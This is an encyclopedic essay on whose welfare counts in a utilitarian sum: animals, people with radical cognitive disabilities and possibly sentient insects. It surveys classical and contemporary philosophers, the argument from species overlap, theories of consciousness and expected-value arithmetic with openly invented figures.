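# Whose welfare counts in a utilitarian sum: animals, severely disabled people and other beings with limited capacities

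## What a utilitarian adds up, and for whom

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, meaning how well each being's life goes for that being. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave the theory its classical form in Britain between the 1780s and the end of the nineteenth century. Because the theory ranks acts by total welfare, anyone applying it must decide which beings have welfare, how much an act changes it, and whether a unit of it counts equally in every being. Each decision can reduce the share of the total that comes from animals, people with severe cognitive disabilities, or other beings with limited capacities. Critics object that utilitarians would therefore have to sacrifice such beings whenever more capable ones stood to gain. An older, opposite objection is that utilitarians would have to sacrifice human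 beings for the sake of pigs.

### Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick on whose happiness counts

In *Of the Limits of the Penal Branch of Jurisprudence*, a chapter of his *Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham divided the beings under human influence that are "susceptible of happiness" into other human beings and other animals. The law treated animals as things, he wrote, because the ancient jurists had neglected their interests. In a footnote he asked why animals' interests had not received as much attention as human ones, with "allowance made for the difference in point of sensibility", and found no good reason. For him the question was not "Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?" Reason and speech could not mark the boundary, he argued, because a grown horse or dog has more of both than a month-old infant.

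Bentham, one of the founders of utilitarianism, let the amount a being can feel alter the calculation, but he gave no extra weight to being human. He fully considered an animal's pain but gave almost no weight to its death, and the same footnote defends eating meat. People gain from it, he wrote, and the animals are "never the worse", because they do not dread the future as humans do and because slaughter usually hurts less than a natural death.

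The Cambridge philosopher William Whewell thought that counting animals refuted utilitarianism. He argued that humans owe each other special regard because of a "universal tie of humanity", and that most people would find it intolerable to give up human happiness whenever doing so produced a surplus of pleasure for cats, dogs and hogs. Mill replied in *A Defense of Bentham* that slaveholders and feudal nobles had felt the same sort of tie to their own group and none to slaves or serfs. He wrote that the principle of utility should be rejected if people who have outgrown selfishness do not call a practice immoral when it causes "more pain to animals than it gives pleasure to man".

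Mill's comparison is a good answer to anyone who rests the whole case on fellow feeling, but it does not fully address Whewell's example. Mill chose a case in which humans hurt animals for pleasure, whereas Whewell imagined humans giving up happiness to make pigs happier. A consistent utilitarian has to accept the trade in both cases, but Mill defended it only in the first, where it is easier to accept.

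In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick asked who the "all" are whose happiness a utilitarian counts. He reported that Bentham, Mill and, he believed, the utilitarian school in general included every being capable of pleasure and pain, and he thought it "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out "any pleasure of any sentient being". He admitted that comparing human with animal pleasures is even more obscure than comparing one person's with another's, but he did not see this as a special problem for utilitarians, because every moralist who takes any account of animal suffering faces it too.

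Sidgwick also held that when someone lives does not change how much their happiness counts, though effects on later generations are less certain. Present choices also affect how many beings will exist in the future, and he concluded that a utilitarian should want the population to grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest. By that rule, a population of 150 with an average of 8 units of happiness each (1,200 in all) is better than a population of 100 with an average of 10 (1,000 in all).

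### Equal consideration of interests

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer restated the classical position as a principle about interests. His *Practical Ethics* (1993) gives its essence as the requirement that people give "equal weight in our moral deliberations to the like interests of all" whom their actions affect. *Animal Liberation Now*, the 2023 rewriting of his best-known book, ties interests to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A mouse has an interest in not being kicked along the road because it will suffer, whereas a stone has no such interest because nothing can affect its welfare. On this account, every sentient being is a moral patient, a being whose interests count for its own sake. Singer uses the term speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism, for giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species.

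In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer starts from equality among humans. People differ in strength, intelligence, kindness and even their capacities for pleasure and pain, so nobody could justifiably demand equality if it depended on equal abilities. He concludes that equality is a prescription for how to treat people, not a description of them. Since equality among humans doesn't depend on ability, Singer sees no principled way to use ability to deny equality to other species.

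Utilitarians often sum this up as "everybody to count for one, and nobody for more than one". The slogan is usually credited to Bentham, but a note in *Wszystkie zwierzęta są równe* (Singer 2023), a Polish translation of the opening of the same book, traces the wording to Mill's paraphrase of a remark of Bentham's. Singer takes the slogan to mean that a given interest gets the same weight whoever has it. Sidgwick used it more narrowly, to choose between distributions when two acts produce the same total happiness for the same number of people. He thought equality was the only choice that needs no special justification. The utilitarian sum relies on Singer's meaning, which doesn't guarantee anyone an equal share.

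Equal consideration does not require equal treatment. In Singer's example, concern for children means teaching them to read, while concern for pigs may mean only leaving them with other pigs, with enough food and room to roam. Dogs and small children cannot vote, so they have no right to, but their pain counts no less because of this.

Equal consideration does not make all lives equally valuable. The principle covers *like* interests, and beings can differ in which interests they have. Arneson (1999) illustrates this in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* with a rat and a child who both have toothaches. If the pains are equally intense, they count the same, and if the rat's is slightly worse, a policymaker who can prevent only one should presumably help the rat. But the child may also have an interest in learning arithmetic, and the rat has no comparable interest. A follower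 of Singer can therefore prefer the child in many conflicts without giving any interest extra weight.

Arneson sees a problem with this. If richer interests count for more, then a creative genius has a stronger claim than an ordinary person, for the same reason that an ordinary person has a stronger claim than a baboon. He adds that a dog's interests in smells and chases may be richer than a human's interests of the same kind, and that it is unclear how to compare a dog's complex interest in sniffing with a child's complex interest in jigsaw puzzles. He argues that utilitarianism can be more or less egalitarian, depending on the theory of value that goes with it.

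### What welfare consists of

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. These have different implications for the welfare of a being that cannot reflect on its life, such as a hen, a newborn or a person whose disability has prevented them from developing self-consciousness (awareness of oneself as existing over time).

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all took this view, though Mill added that some pleasures are higher in quality than others. A being can have welfare of this kind without being able to reflect, but reflection does change what it feels. Someone who cannot think about next week will not dread an operation, but may suffer more during it because they do not know that the pain will stop. We therefore cannot tell from a being's inability to reflect whether its pains are milder or worse than those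 of people who can.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the one living it gets what he or she wants. On this view, an animal that wants food, warmth or company has welfare. It lacks desires that span a lifetime, such as the wish to finish a book or see a grandchild grow up, so it has fewer desires that can be satisfied or frustrated. Some versions of the theory count only the desires a person would endorse after informed reflection. If a being cannot reflect, defenders of these versions must either accept that it has no welfare, which is hard to believe of a dog in pain, or find a substitute for its endorsement.

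Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for a being whether or not it enjoys or wants them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, love, achievement, virtue and happiness. A being that cannot reflect has no access to some of these, so the best life possible for it may be less good. The size of any difference depends largely on whether the list ranks abstract thought or love highest, since many beings that cannot think abstractly are capable of affection and play. A limit on how good a being's life can be also implies nothing about how bad it can be, since agony can be as bad for a being that lacks theoretical knowledge as for one that has it.

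A single sum needs a common measure of welfare, and one theory for all beings is simpler than a separate theory for each species. Someone might still reject the comparison on the grounds that welfare is a different thing for different species, since flying is good for birds but not for fish. But birds fly to feed, mate and escape. If flying is good only for what it brings, both animals may benefit from the same underlying goods and reach them in different ways.

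On one of Arneson's two extreme views, pleasure is the only good and pleasures differ only in magnitude, so equal pleasures count equally in every creature that can feel them. On the other, the highest intellectual accomplishments greatly outweigh all lesser satisfactions, so some people's interests carry very little weight beside those of others, a harsh result even for many people with no disability.

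### The sum written out

The pieces fit into one working formula:

**expected value of an act = Σ (probability of sentience × status weight × change in welfare)**

The sign Σ means that we calculate the product for each being the act affects and then add up the products. *Probability of sentience* discounts the welfare of beings that may feel nothing. *Change in welfare* is how much better or worse off the act would make the being, compared with the alternative, assuming it is sentient. *Status weight* is a multiplier that makes a unit of welfare count for more in some beings than in others.

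On the unitarian view, every being has the same status weight, which can be set to 1 and ignored. Singer's equal consideration fits this view, as does Sidgwick's refusal to exclude any sentient being's pleasure. On the hierarchical view, the weights differ, usually with mental capacities, and the philosopher Shelly Kagan has defended multipliers of this kind. Arneson sketches a simple version called Threshold Utilitarianism, in which the interests of any being above a certain level of cognitive ability count extra. A small child's pleasure in candy would then matter more than an exactly similar pleasure in a monkey or a rat. This is closer to common opinion, but its defenders have to explain why ability should matter so much at the threshold and not at all above it.

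Suppose a farmer is deciding whether to spray a barn with insecticide. Spraying would save the farmer an evening of unpleasant work, irritate a pig's skin for several days and kill a fly slowly. The numbers in the table are invented, only to show how the arithmetic works.

| Being | Probability of sentience | Change in welfare | Product, all weights 1 | Product, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
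| Farmer | 1 | +4 | +4 | +4 (weight 1) |
| Pig | 0.95 | −5 | −4.75 | −2.375 (weight 0.5) |
| Fly | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.01 (weight 0.1) |
| **Total** | | | **−0.85** | **+1.615** |

The farmer should spray under the unequal weights but not under equal ones. A different estimate of the pig's discomfort can also reverse the verdict. If the discomfort is 4 units instead of 5, the total with equal weights becomes +0.1, and the farmer should spray. Two people can thus agree that the pig's interests deserve full consideration and still disagree about whether to spray, because they disagree about how much the pig suffers. The number of animals can also change the verdict. With a thousand flies in the barn instead of one, the flies contribute −100 under equal weights and −10 under unequal ones, so the farmer should not spray in either case, even though each fly is probably not sentient.

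Weighting welfare by mental capacities rather than species would also make some human beings' welfare count for less. If a pig's welfare gets a weight of 0.5 because of its mental capacities, so does the welfare of a person with similar capacities, whereas equal weights would count that person's pain in full.

A utilitarian sum presupposes that welfare comes in amounts. Sidgwick acknowledged that every pleasure and pain must have some intensity, positive, negative or zero, that we can at least roughly weigh against any other, or else talk of the greatest happiness is "a mathematical absurdity". He did not expect precise estimates, but thought they should be no rougher than necessary. Singer adds that many practical conclusions hold despite the uncertainty. Even if people spared animals only when the human interests at stake were plainly much smaller than the animals', they would have to change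 their diet, their farming and much of their research.

### Why an act utilitarian can do without moral status

Many philosophers approach these cases through the idea of moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains that they usually take this status to depend on a threshold. All beings with enough of some attribute, such as rationality, have the same set of rights, and having more of the attribute adds nothing. Beings below the threshold may have some protections, but not the same set.

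An act utilitarian, who applies the test of total welfare to each act separately, does not need moral status as a basic idea. A being must be able to fare well or badly to enter the sum, and its claim on others varies with the strength, character and number of its interests. It does not have to be capable of owing anything in return, so infants and animals enter on the same terms as adults. If denying some human beings full moral status would cause enough distress or abuse, a utilitarian has an indirect reason to support a policy of treating everyone as though they had it. The strength of that reason depends on how much distress or abuse the denial would actually cause, and opponents of utilitarianism want a protection that does not depend on such facts.

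### Which disabled people the dispute concerns

The phrase "severely disabled people" covers two debates that are easily confused. The philosophical debate about whether some human beings matter less concerns radical cognitive disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this term for disabilities, present from birth or early life, that limit or prevent the development of capacities such as self-consciousness, practical reasoning (thinking about what to do and acting accordingly) or responding to moral demands. Dementia and brain injury in adults raise separate questions about a person's relation to their earlier self.

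Radical cognitive disability is a category that philosophers stipulate for the sake of argument, not a diagnosis or a synonym for a clinical label such as "profound intellectual disability". Few contemporary philosophers would deny that people with mild or moderate cognitive disabilities have the capacities in question, but whether anyone lacks them is disputed. Eva Kittay argues that there is no reason to assume that anyone does. Jeff McMahan replies that the brain develops continuously before and after birth, so development has very likely stopped in some people before these capacities appeared. Even if McMahan is right, it is hard to tell whether a particular person belongs in the category, because tests can miss unusual forms of thought, especially nonverbal ones.

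Disability scholars also object to the stipulation. They point out that readers will take the words to refer to real people, whatever the philosopher intended. The history of the debate partly supports this objection. Most of the philosophers who brought disabled people into the argument were trying to establish something about animals or fetuses, and the implications for disabled people were a by-product.

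Physical disability raises a different question for utilitarians, which is how to allocate resources and health care. According to the encyclopedia's entry, no serious philosopher is known to hold that people who cannot see, hear or use their legs have a lower moral status. Some methods of rationing treatment multiply each year of life by a score for its quality, so they assign less value to extending the life of a person whose disability lowers the score. Defenders of these methods insist that they regard disabled people as moral equals, but critics doubt that this view is compatible with the methods.

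## Which beings are counted at all

Bentham, Sidgwick and Singer count every sentient being. Other philosophers set a stricter requirement, such as self-consciousness, moral agency or membership of the human species. A few have argued that sentience itself requires the ability to reflect. If they are right, many animals and some human beings have no welfare on a hedonist view.

### Four entry tests

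In an interview with Jacobsen, *Jeff Sebo on Ethics, Sentience, and the Future of Moral Consideration*, the New York University philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguishes consciousness, sentience and agency, which people usually have together. Consciousness is broader than sentience because it includes experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Agency is the ability to set and pursue one's own goals. A being might see colours without liking or disliking anything, or pursue goals without feeling anything. A hedonist would leave both out of the sum, but a desire theorist might include the one with goals.

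More animals pass the sentience test than scientists used to think. The philosopher Jonathan Birch's *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (2025) reports this change and cites the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024) as a sign of it. The declaration's signatories found strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and a "realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. Much of the evidence is behaviour that, in a human, conscious processing would explain well. *An emerging new picture of animal consciousness* compares such behaviour to the symptoms of a disease, which make the disease more likely without proving it. Nearly all humans pass the test, including newborns and people with radical cognitive disabilities. The usual exception is infants with anencephaly, who are born without most of the brain.

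Self-consciousness is a much harder test to pass than sentience. Philosophers who use it argue that a being without self-consciousness cannot care about its own future. Singer uses it to judge how wrong it is to kill a being, but uses sentience to decide whether the being's interests count at all. Newborns fail the self-consciousness test, as do people whose disability has prevented self-consciousness from developing. Great apes and a few other animals may pass it.

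Moral agency, the capacity to act on moral reasons and answer for what one does, is an even more demanding requirement. Followers of Kant value it because they think an autonomous will commands respect. Contractualists, who take morality to consist of rules that people could agree on, value it because an agreement requires parties who can make it. In *The animals issue*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes rational agents who choose rules for their mutual benefit without knowing their own strengths and weaknesses. Neither pigs nor infants could take part in such a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some versions might also exclude psychopaths, if psychopaths cannot recognise moral reasons or be moved by them.

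The contractualist T. M. Scanlon tries to include the excluded humans through trustees. He argues that the "tie of birth" gives people reason to treat a human being with limited capacities as human, and that a trustee can object to proposed rules on that person's behalf. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers compare a trustee to a prosthetic limb. They suggest that the trustee can carry out part of a person's thinking by drawing out that person's attitudes and preferences. This is plausible for someone who has preferences to draw out, but if the trustee does all the thinking, it is hard to see how the thoughts belong to the person represented. A trustee could also speak for a chimpanzee, so anyone who uses trustees to protect only humans needs a further reason for excluding animals.

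Membership of the human species is the only one of these tests that every human passes and every animal fails. Sebo questions it by asking what you would owe a roommate if a genetic test showed that they were a Neanderthal. The roommate would still have projects, friendships and feelings, and Sebo thinks the roommate would obviously still matter for their own sake.

| Entry test | Animals that pass | Humans who pass |
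|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Mammals and birds; possibly all other vertebrates and many invertebrates | Nearly everyone, except those with no capacity for consciousness |
| Self-consciousness | Possibly great apes and a few others | Most people past infancy, but not people with the most radical cognitive disabilities |
| Moral agency | Few or none | Most adults and older children, but not infants or people with radical cognitive disabilities |
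| Human species | None | Everyone, and on most readings embryos too |

### The argument from species overlap

The tests based on mental capacities do not separate humans from animals. Many animals pass any test that every conscious human being can pass, and any test hard enough to exclude all animals also excludes some people. Philosophers call the argument built on this overlap the "argument from marginal cases". Critics such as Licia Carlson and Eva Kittay find its comparisons between disabled people and animals unnecessary and offensive.

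The argument starts from four claims that many people find plausible but that cannot all be true:

1. It is wrong to use any human being who cannot consent in painful or lethal research that will not benefit that person.
2. It is permissible to use some animals, such as monkeys, in research of this kind.
3. If it is wrong to treat one being in a way that is permissible for another, the protected being has some morally relevant capacity that the other lacks.
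4. Some human beings have no morally relevant capacity that those animals lack.

Common opinion protects a person but not a monkey, even when the person has no morally relevant capacity that the monkey lacks. In that case, the difference in protection cannot depend on their capacities.

Actual research rules resemble this example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports broad agreement that most primate research is acceptable if it could contribute significantly to human health and researchers minimize harm. Researchers may not enrol people with cognitive disabilities in potentially harmful studies unless those people are likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and their legal representatives consent. These protections apply even to someone who understands the research no better than a primate does.

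One way to remove the contradiction is to give animals more protection. Singer and most other philosophers who base moral status on individual capacities take this approach. A utilitarian doesn't need the argument to reach the same conclusion, because a monkey's pain already counts as much as a similar human pain. But a utilitarian does not treat either prohibition as absolute. Research that hurt a few beings and spared many others worse suffering could be right whether its subjects were monkeys or people, so giving animals' interests full weight does not guarantee that either will never be used this way.

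Another way to be consistent is to give some human beings less protection, which the philosopher R. G. Frey accepted. The argument allows this, since rejecting either the first claim or the second restores consistency. Most people who accept the argument choose instead to give animals more protection, because they are surer that the research on disabled people would be wrong than that the research on monkeys is right.

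Jeff McMahan argues that our beliefs about animals and about people with severe cognitive disabilities should both change so that they converge, but that beliefs about animals must "be more extensively revised." He does not think that raising the moral status of animals is enough. If it is seriously wrong to kill an infant with anencephaly, and if capacities alone matter, then it must be seriously wrong to kill an animal that has no capacity for consciousness at all. McMahan finds this conclusion unacceptable. The example is not much of a problem for a hedonist, who sees no loss of welfare to either being and would look instead at the effects on parents and others.

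The remaining option is to find a trait that all humans and no animals have. Several philosophers have looked for capacities that are more common among humans than rationality, such as communicating, caring about things, or giving and receiving love. Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum propose an individual's capacity to join whoever is raising them in incomplete versions of activities characteristic of typical human adults. These proposals cover many people whom a rationality test excludes, but they leave out people with the most significant impairments. Some also include animals, since many dogs give and receive affection.

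Potential covers more people, since most infants will develop the relevant capacities. But Joel Feinberg argued that the mere potential for an attribute does not justify treating someone as though they already had it. For example, a child who may become president does not yet command the army. Some human beings also never have the potential, in any sense that would distinguish them from many animals. Matthew Liao therefore proposes the genetic basis for moral agency as the criterion. This includes nearly everyone, even people whose injuries or illnesses prevented them from ever developing agency. It also includes almost all human embryos, and applying it requires distinguishing genomes that have the basis for agency from genomes that lack it, which is difficult.

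Liao's criterion raises a further difficulty for a utilitarian. If two beings feel the same pain, it is no worse for the one that has genes for a capacity it will never have, so those genes could affect the sum only through a status weight. The same difficulty arises for those who reject the third claim and hold that species membership or family ties can justify protection by themselves.

Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas reject the argument because, they say, we are more confident that all human beings are morally equal, and superior to other animals, than we are in any argument to the contrary. They model this reply on G. E. Moore's answer to sceptics about the external world. The reply shows that a person can reasonably reject the argument without knowing which premise is false, but it persuades only those who start with that confidence. McMahan objects that firm convictions still need scrutiny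 when they conflict with others, and Singer gives such convictions no presumptive authority.

### Does experience require reflection?

The sentience test seems inclusive because hardly anyone thinks that a pig must be able to think about its pain to feel it. Carruthers (1989), in *Brute Experience*, argued that it must. He began with a driver who is lost in thought and steers around a double-parked lorry without being aware of seeing it. The driver must have seen the lorry in some sense to avoid it. Carruthers also cited blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field but can often point to a light there or catch a ball. He concluded that some experiences guide behaviour without feeling like anything.

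Carruthers then proposed that what makes an experience conscious is that the person having it can think about it, and can think about those thoughts in turn. A driver who sees the lorry consciously can think "that lorry is badly parked" and then notice that the thought was uncharitable. The driver lost in thought cannot do this with what he sees. Carruthers assumed that dogs, cats, sheep, pigs and chickens do not think things to themselves in this way, so he inferred that none of their experiences, including their pains, are conscious.

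To show what this implied for ethics, Carruthers imagined a patient called Mary who screams and pulls away when someone hurts her legs but sincerely reports feeling nothing. If Mary were screaming loudest after an accident, he argued, a doctor who knew about her condition should treat the other victims first, other things being equal. He thought that animals were in Mary's position. He concluded that people should set aside their sympathy for animals whenever it threatened to affect other humans in a morally significant way, and that it was wrong to relieve animal pain with money that could be spent on people.

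The steps from vision to pain are the weakest part of this case. Carruthers admitted that there was no uncontroversial human example of nonconscious pain, and Mary is imaginary. Unlike a pig, she can also tell the doctor that she feels nothing. The driver may have seen the lorry consciously and forgotten it at once. Carruthers rejected memory as the mark of consciousness because it does not explain what makes a memory conscious, but that objection does not show that the driver felt nothing at the time. *Peter Carruthers and brute experience* (2004) likewise argues that Carruthers left key premises undefended.

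Carruthers later gave up both the moral conclusion and the theory. In *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999), he still assumed that most animals lack felt experience, but he argued that this need not rule out sympathy for them. Some patients on certain types of morphine say that their pain feels exactly the same but no longer bothers them. Carruthers took this to show that pain harms people because they want it to stop, and that the most basic psychological harm is a thwarted desire. The subject must register that the desire has been thwarted, but he argued that this need not feel like anything. In the terms of the previous section, he replaced a hedonist account of harm with a desire account, which allows animals to count in the sum again.

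By 2019 Carruthers had also adopted a different theory, on which an experience is conscious when the brain broadcasts its content to many systems at once, such as those for memory, planning and speech. In *The Positive Semantic Argument* (2020) he concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals or human infants are conscious in the felt sense. He reasons that people pick out felt experience from the inside, as "states like this". To ask whether a monkey has such states is to ask what it would judge if it had the same dispositions to judge as the person asking. But a monkey with those dispositions would have a very different mind, so the question has no answer. According to Simon's review of *Human and Animal Minds*, the 2019 book in which Carruthers set out this view, Carruthers extends the conclusion to people with severe cognitive impairments.

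If there is no fact about whether a fish is sentient, a hedonist's arithmetic faces a worse problem than ordinary doubt. Someone who puts the probability that the fish is sentient at 60% assumes that it either is or is not, and without such a fact, 60% is not a probability of anything. Simon doubts that the problem is this serious, because a word can refer to a natural category even if the people who use it could not define that category. "Water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew any chemistry, and "conscious" may likewise refer to some natural feature of brains that scientists have yet to identify. There would then be a fact about which animals have that feature, and people would just not know it.

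Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the founder of the online forum LessWrong, still defends a reflection requirement. He holds that a simple process such as learning from punishment feels like something only when it belongs to a "cognitively reflective, self-modely thing", meaning a mind that represents itself as someone to whom things happen. He is confident that chickens are not sentient, and he would be astonished to find that newborn babies were. He also takes seriously the possibility that he is conscious only when he wonders whether he is. *I Really Don't Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky's Position on Consciousness* (2021), by the forum user Jemist, collects his main statements.

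In *Eliezer Yudkowsky Thinks Chickens (and Babies) Aren't Conscious and I Know Why*, Rival Voices compares the dispute over whether experience depends on reflection to the question of whether a refrigerator light is always on. Most people think that experience is already there and that reflection only notices it. On Yudkowsky's view, looking turns the light on, and people then wrongly suppose that it was on all along. The comparison also shows why introspection cannot settle the matter, since anyone who checks whether they were having unreflective experiences is reflecting.

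Jemist objects that Yudkowsky has picked one of many odd things that human brains do without showing why this one produces experience, rather than the way brains combine the senses or predict their inputs. Jemist gives the theory a probability of about 15%. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replies that Yudkowsky's confidence has a different basis. As Soares understands him, Yudkowsky asks what mental processes lead people to talk about consciousness, and believes he can describe much of an algorithm that would talk about it for the same reasons. He then looks for signs of the algorithm's components in animals and does not find them in chickens. But Soares acknowledges that Yudkowsky has not published the list of components, so other people cannot check it. Even a complete account of why humans talk about pain would not settle whether the processes that produce the talk also produce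 the pain.

Bensinger's *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness* (2021) gives more modest reasons to think that suffering needs complex machinery. Human pain depends heavily on interpretation, hypnosis can reduce it, and people rarely report agony in dreams or after sudden disruptions of brain function. He also cites neuroscientist Barbara Finlay's hypothesis that human pain grew stronger because people in pain could expect help from others. These observations support some doubt about how much other species suffer, but not near-certainty that chickens feel nothing. Bensinger does not claim such certainty, and says he would probably bet that chickens suffer if they are conscious at all.

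The main objection to a reflection requirement is that it excludes infants. Carruthers accepted in 1989 that babies' pains were probably nonconscious too. He thought people should sympathise with babies anyway, as a "useful fiction", because how adults respond to a baby's pain affects the person the baby will become. Yudkowsky also opposes hurting newborns, in case the pain reduces their later welfare. These reasons do not cover a baby who will die within days, or a person whose disability means that reflection will never develop. A utilitarian who required reflection would need some reason other than the welfare of these individuals to relieve their pain.

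Many people would treat this as proof that the theory is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* notes that philosophers sometimes judge theories of consciousness by what they imply about animals and infants, and that this raises the question of how much such judgements should count against theoretical arguments. Disliking what a theory implies doesn't establish what a newborn feels. But the reflection theories rest on disputed thought experiments and an unpublished model, while a newborn's cries and grimaces are the same kind of evidence of pain that people rely on with adults who cannot speak. By that comparison, the claim that infants feel pain is better supported than the theories.

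### Mistakes about who has a capacity

Applying any of these tests to an actual person requires evidence about that person's mind. McMahan's "existence argument" is that some people very likely never develop self-consciousness, but it does not help anyone identify them. Kittay and McMahan also disagree about whether the evidence researchers use to judge an animal's abilities is equally good for judging a human being's.

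Outward behaviour can be a misleading guide to what people with brain injuries understand. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien et al., 2024, *New England Journal of Medicine*) reports a study of 353 adults at six centres, 241 of whom gave no visible response to spoken commands. The researchers asked participants to perform mental tasks, such as imagining opening and closing a hand, and recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, EEG or both. In 60 of the 241 unresponsive patients (25%), brain activity followed the instructions. These patients had apparently understood a request, remembered it and kept up the task, with no sign of this visible at the bedside.

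The brain recordings also missed people. Of another 112 participants who visibly responded to commands, only 43 (38%) showed a response on the recordings. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that someone is unaware. The tasks also require language, memory and sustained attention, so a person could fail them and still feel pain.

The 25% figure cannot be applied to people with lifelong cognitive disabilities, because the participants had acquired their injuries and were not a random sample. Most people with lifelong disabilities are plainly awake and responsive, and the uncertainty is about whether they are self-conscious or capable of practical reasoning. But their abilities may be just as hard to detect. Philosophers who make self-consciousness a condition of protection must therefore expect to exclude some people who have it. The sentience test is less prone to this error, because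 signs of pleasure and distress are easier to recognise than signs of a sense of one's own future.

### A cut-off or a probability

A decision-maker who is unsure whether a being is sentient can count its welfare only if the probability of sentience passes a cut-off, or can multiply its welfare by that probability. With a 10% cut-off, a being with an 11% chance of sentience gets full consideration and one with a 9% chance gets none, so a slight change in the evidence can move a whole species in or out of the sum. Multiplying avoids this jump, since the two beings get 11% and 9% of the weight they would have if they were certainly sentient.

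Multiplying welfare by the probability of sentience is a problem because huge numbers can make up for tiny probabilities. Suppose a spraying programme would benefit 2,000 people by 3 units of welfare each and kill 10 billion insects. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that these insects are sentient, and that if they are, each loses 0.01 units. These figures are invented, and the last one assumes that an insect has very little to lose.

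- People: 2,000 × 3 = **+6,000**
- Insects: 10,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = **−1,000,000**
- Total: **−994,000**

The insects' expected loss is about 167 times the people's gain. The programme's total would be positive only if the chance of sentience were below 0.006%, and nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell 0.006% from 0.06%. With a cut-off at 5%, the insects would not be counted and the total would be +6,000.

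The 1% in this example is the chance that the insects are sentient, not the share of them that are. If they belong to one species, then probably either all of them are sentient or none are. The programme therefore has a 99% chance of bringing 6,000 units of benefit and harming nobody, and a 1% chance of causing a loss of nearly 100 million units. A utilitarian who maximises expected welfare must cancel it and give up a benefit that would almost certainly harm nobody. People who find this absurd may be objecting to the use of expected values for very small chances rather than to counting insects, since the same problem arises with a 1% chance of a disaster that would kill a very large number of humans.

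Sebo largely accepts the arithmetic. He told Jacobsen that uncertainty should never lead people to "round down to zero", and that a being with a realistic possibility of sentience deserves at least some consideration. He discusses the numbers in *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023), named after the idea that a large enough population of insects could have more welfare than a smaller population of humans. He calls a more extreme case "Pascal's bugging", in which vast numbers of tiny creatures take priority although the chance that they feel anything is astronomically low. Sebo thinks that utilitarians should take both possibilities seriously, but that they have practical reasons not to devote everything to insects now. People know little about what would make an insect's life better, and they have to look after themselves and their societies to be able to help others. These reasons are strong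 against ambitious schemes to improve insects' lives, but weaker in the spraying case, where sparing the insects only requires people to do nothing.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known about the being to design precautions for it. For these candidates, he asks which precautions would be proportionate to the risk, rather than multiplying their interests by a probability of sentience. He wants panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, to decide. A panel might require the sprayers to use a faster-acting poison, or to spray only where crops are in danger, without agreeing on whether the chance of sentience is 1% or 10%. This keeps remote possibilities from determining policy, but it doesn't produce the single total that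 a utilitarian wants. Panel members still have to decide how much human benefit to forgo for ten billion insects, and Birch gives them no formula for comparing the two.

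## How much welfare a being is capable of

Two beings can both count in a utilitarian sum and still have very different amounts of welfare to gain or lose. If the worst pain a human can feel is ten times as intense as the worst a hen can feel, sparing the human that pain adds ten times as much to the total as sparing the hen hers, even if a unit of welfare counts the same in both. Mill argued that beings with higher faculties have more to gain and lose. Researchers have since tried to measure the differences between species, and in the best-known estimates pigs and chickens are closer to humans than many people expect.

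### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill answered critics who said that a theory based on pleasure was fit only for swine. He argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. On his view, one pleasure is higher than another if almost everyone who knows both well prefers it and would not give it up for any amount of the other. Mill believed that such people favour pleasures that use their higher faculties. He wrote that few people would agree to become an animal in return for a full supply of its pleasures, and that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool. He concluded that it is "better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied", and that a pig would disagree only because it had not experienced a human's pleasures.

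Mill also thought a being with higher faculties could probably suffer more acutely and in more ways. In current terms, he thought it had a larger welfare range, which is the difference between the best and worst welfare a being can have at one time.

But Mill's judges also know only one side of the comparison. Someone who has enjoyed both a meal and a poem can compare those two human pleasures, but has never enjoyed a meal as a pig does, with a pig's sense of smell and no interest in poems. Nor has a philosopher lived as someone whose disability prevented them from ever learning to speak. The judges' preferences may also reflect something other than welfare. A person has reason to dread turning into a pig because it would end their friendships and plans, but a pig has not lost any of these. A survey that asked people how many years as a chimpanzee they would accept in place of one more year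 of human life would have the same problem.

Mill's test also doesn't provide the ratio a utilitarian needs to compare a hen's relief with a person's. If no amount of a lower pleasure can make up for the loss of a higher one, no number of contented pigs could outweigh one reader's enjoyment of a poem.

### Why feelings are hard to compare

Animal welfare scientists can often tell that hens are worse off in one kind of housing than in another, but they have no agreed way to tell whether a hen is worse off than a pig. Farmers dock pigs' tails, trim chickens' beaks and clip salmon's fins, and *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* asks which of these practices is worst for the animal, a question that advocates with limited money need answered.

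An animal's choices show only how it ranks its own experiences. If a hen will push through as heavy a door to reach a nest as to reach food, she probably wants the two about equally. Many such tests could place all her experiences on one scale, but they would not show how that scale compares with a pig's, because she might make the same choices if all her feelings were twice as intense.

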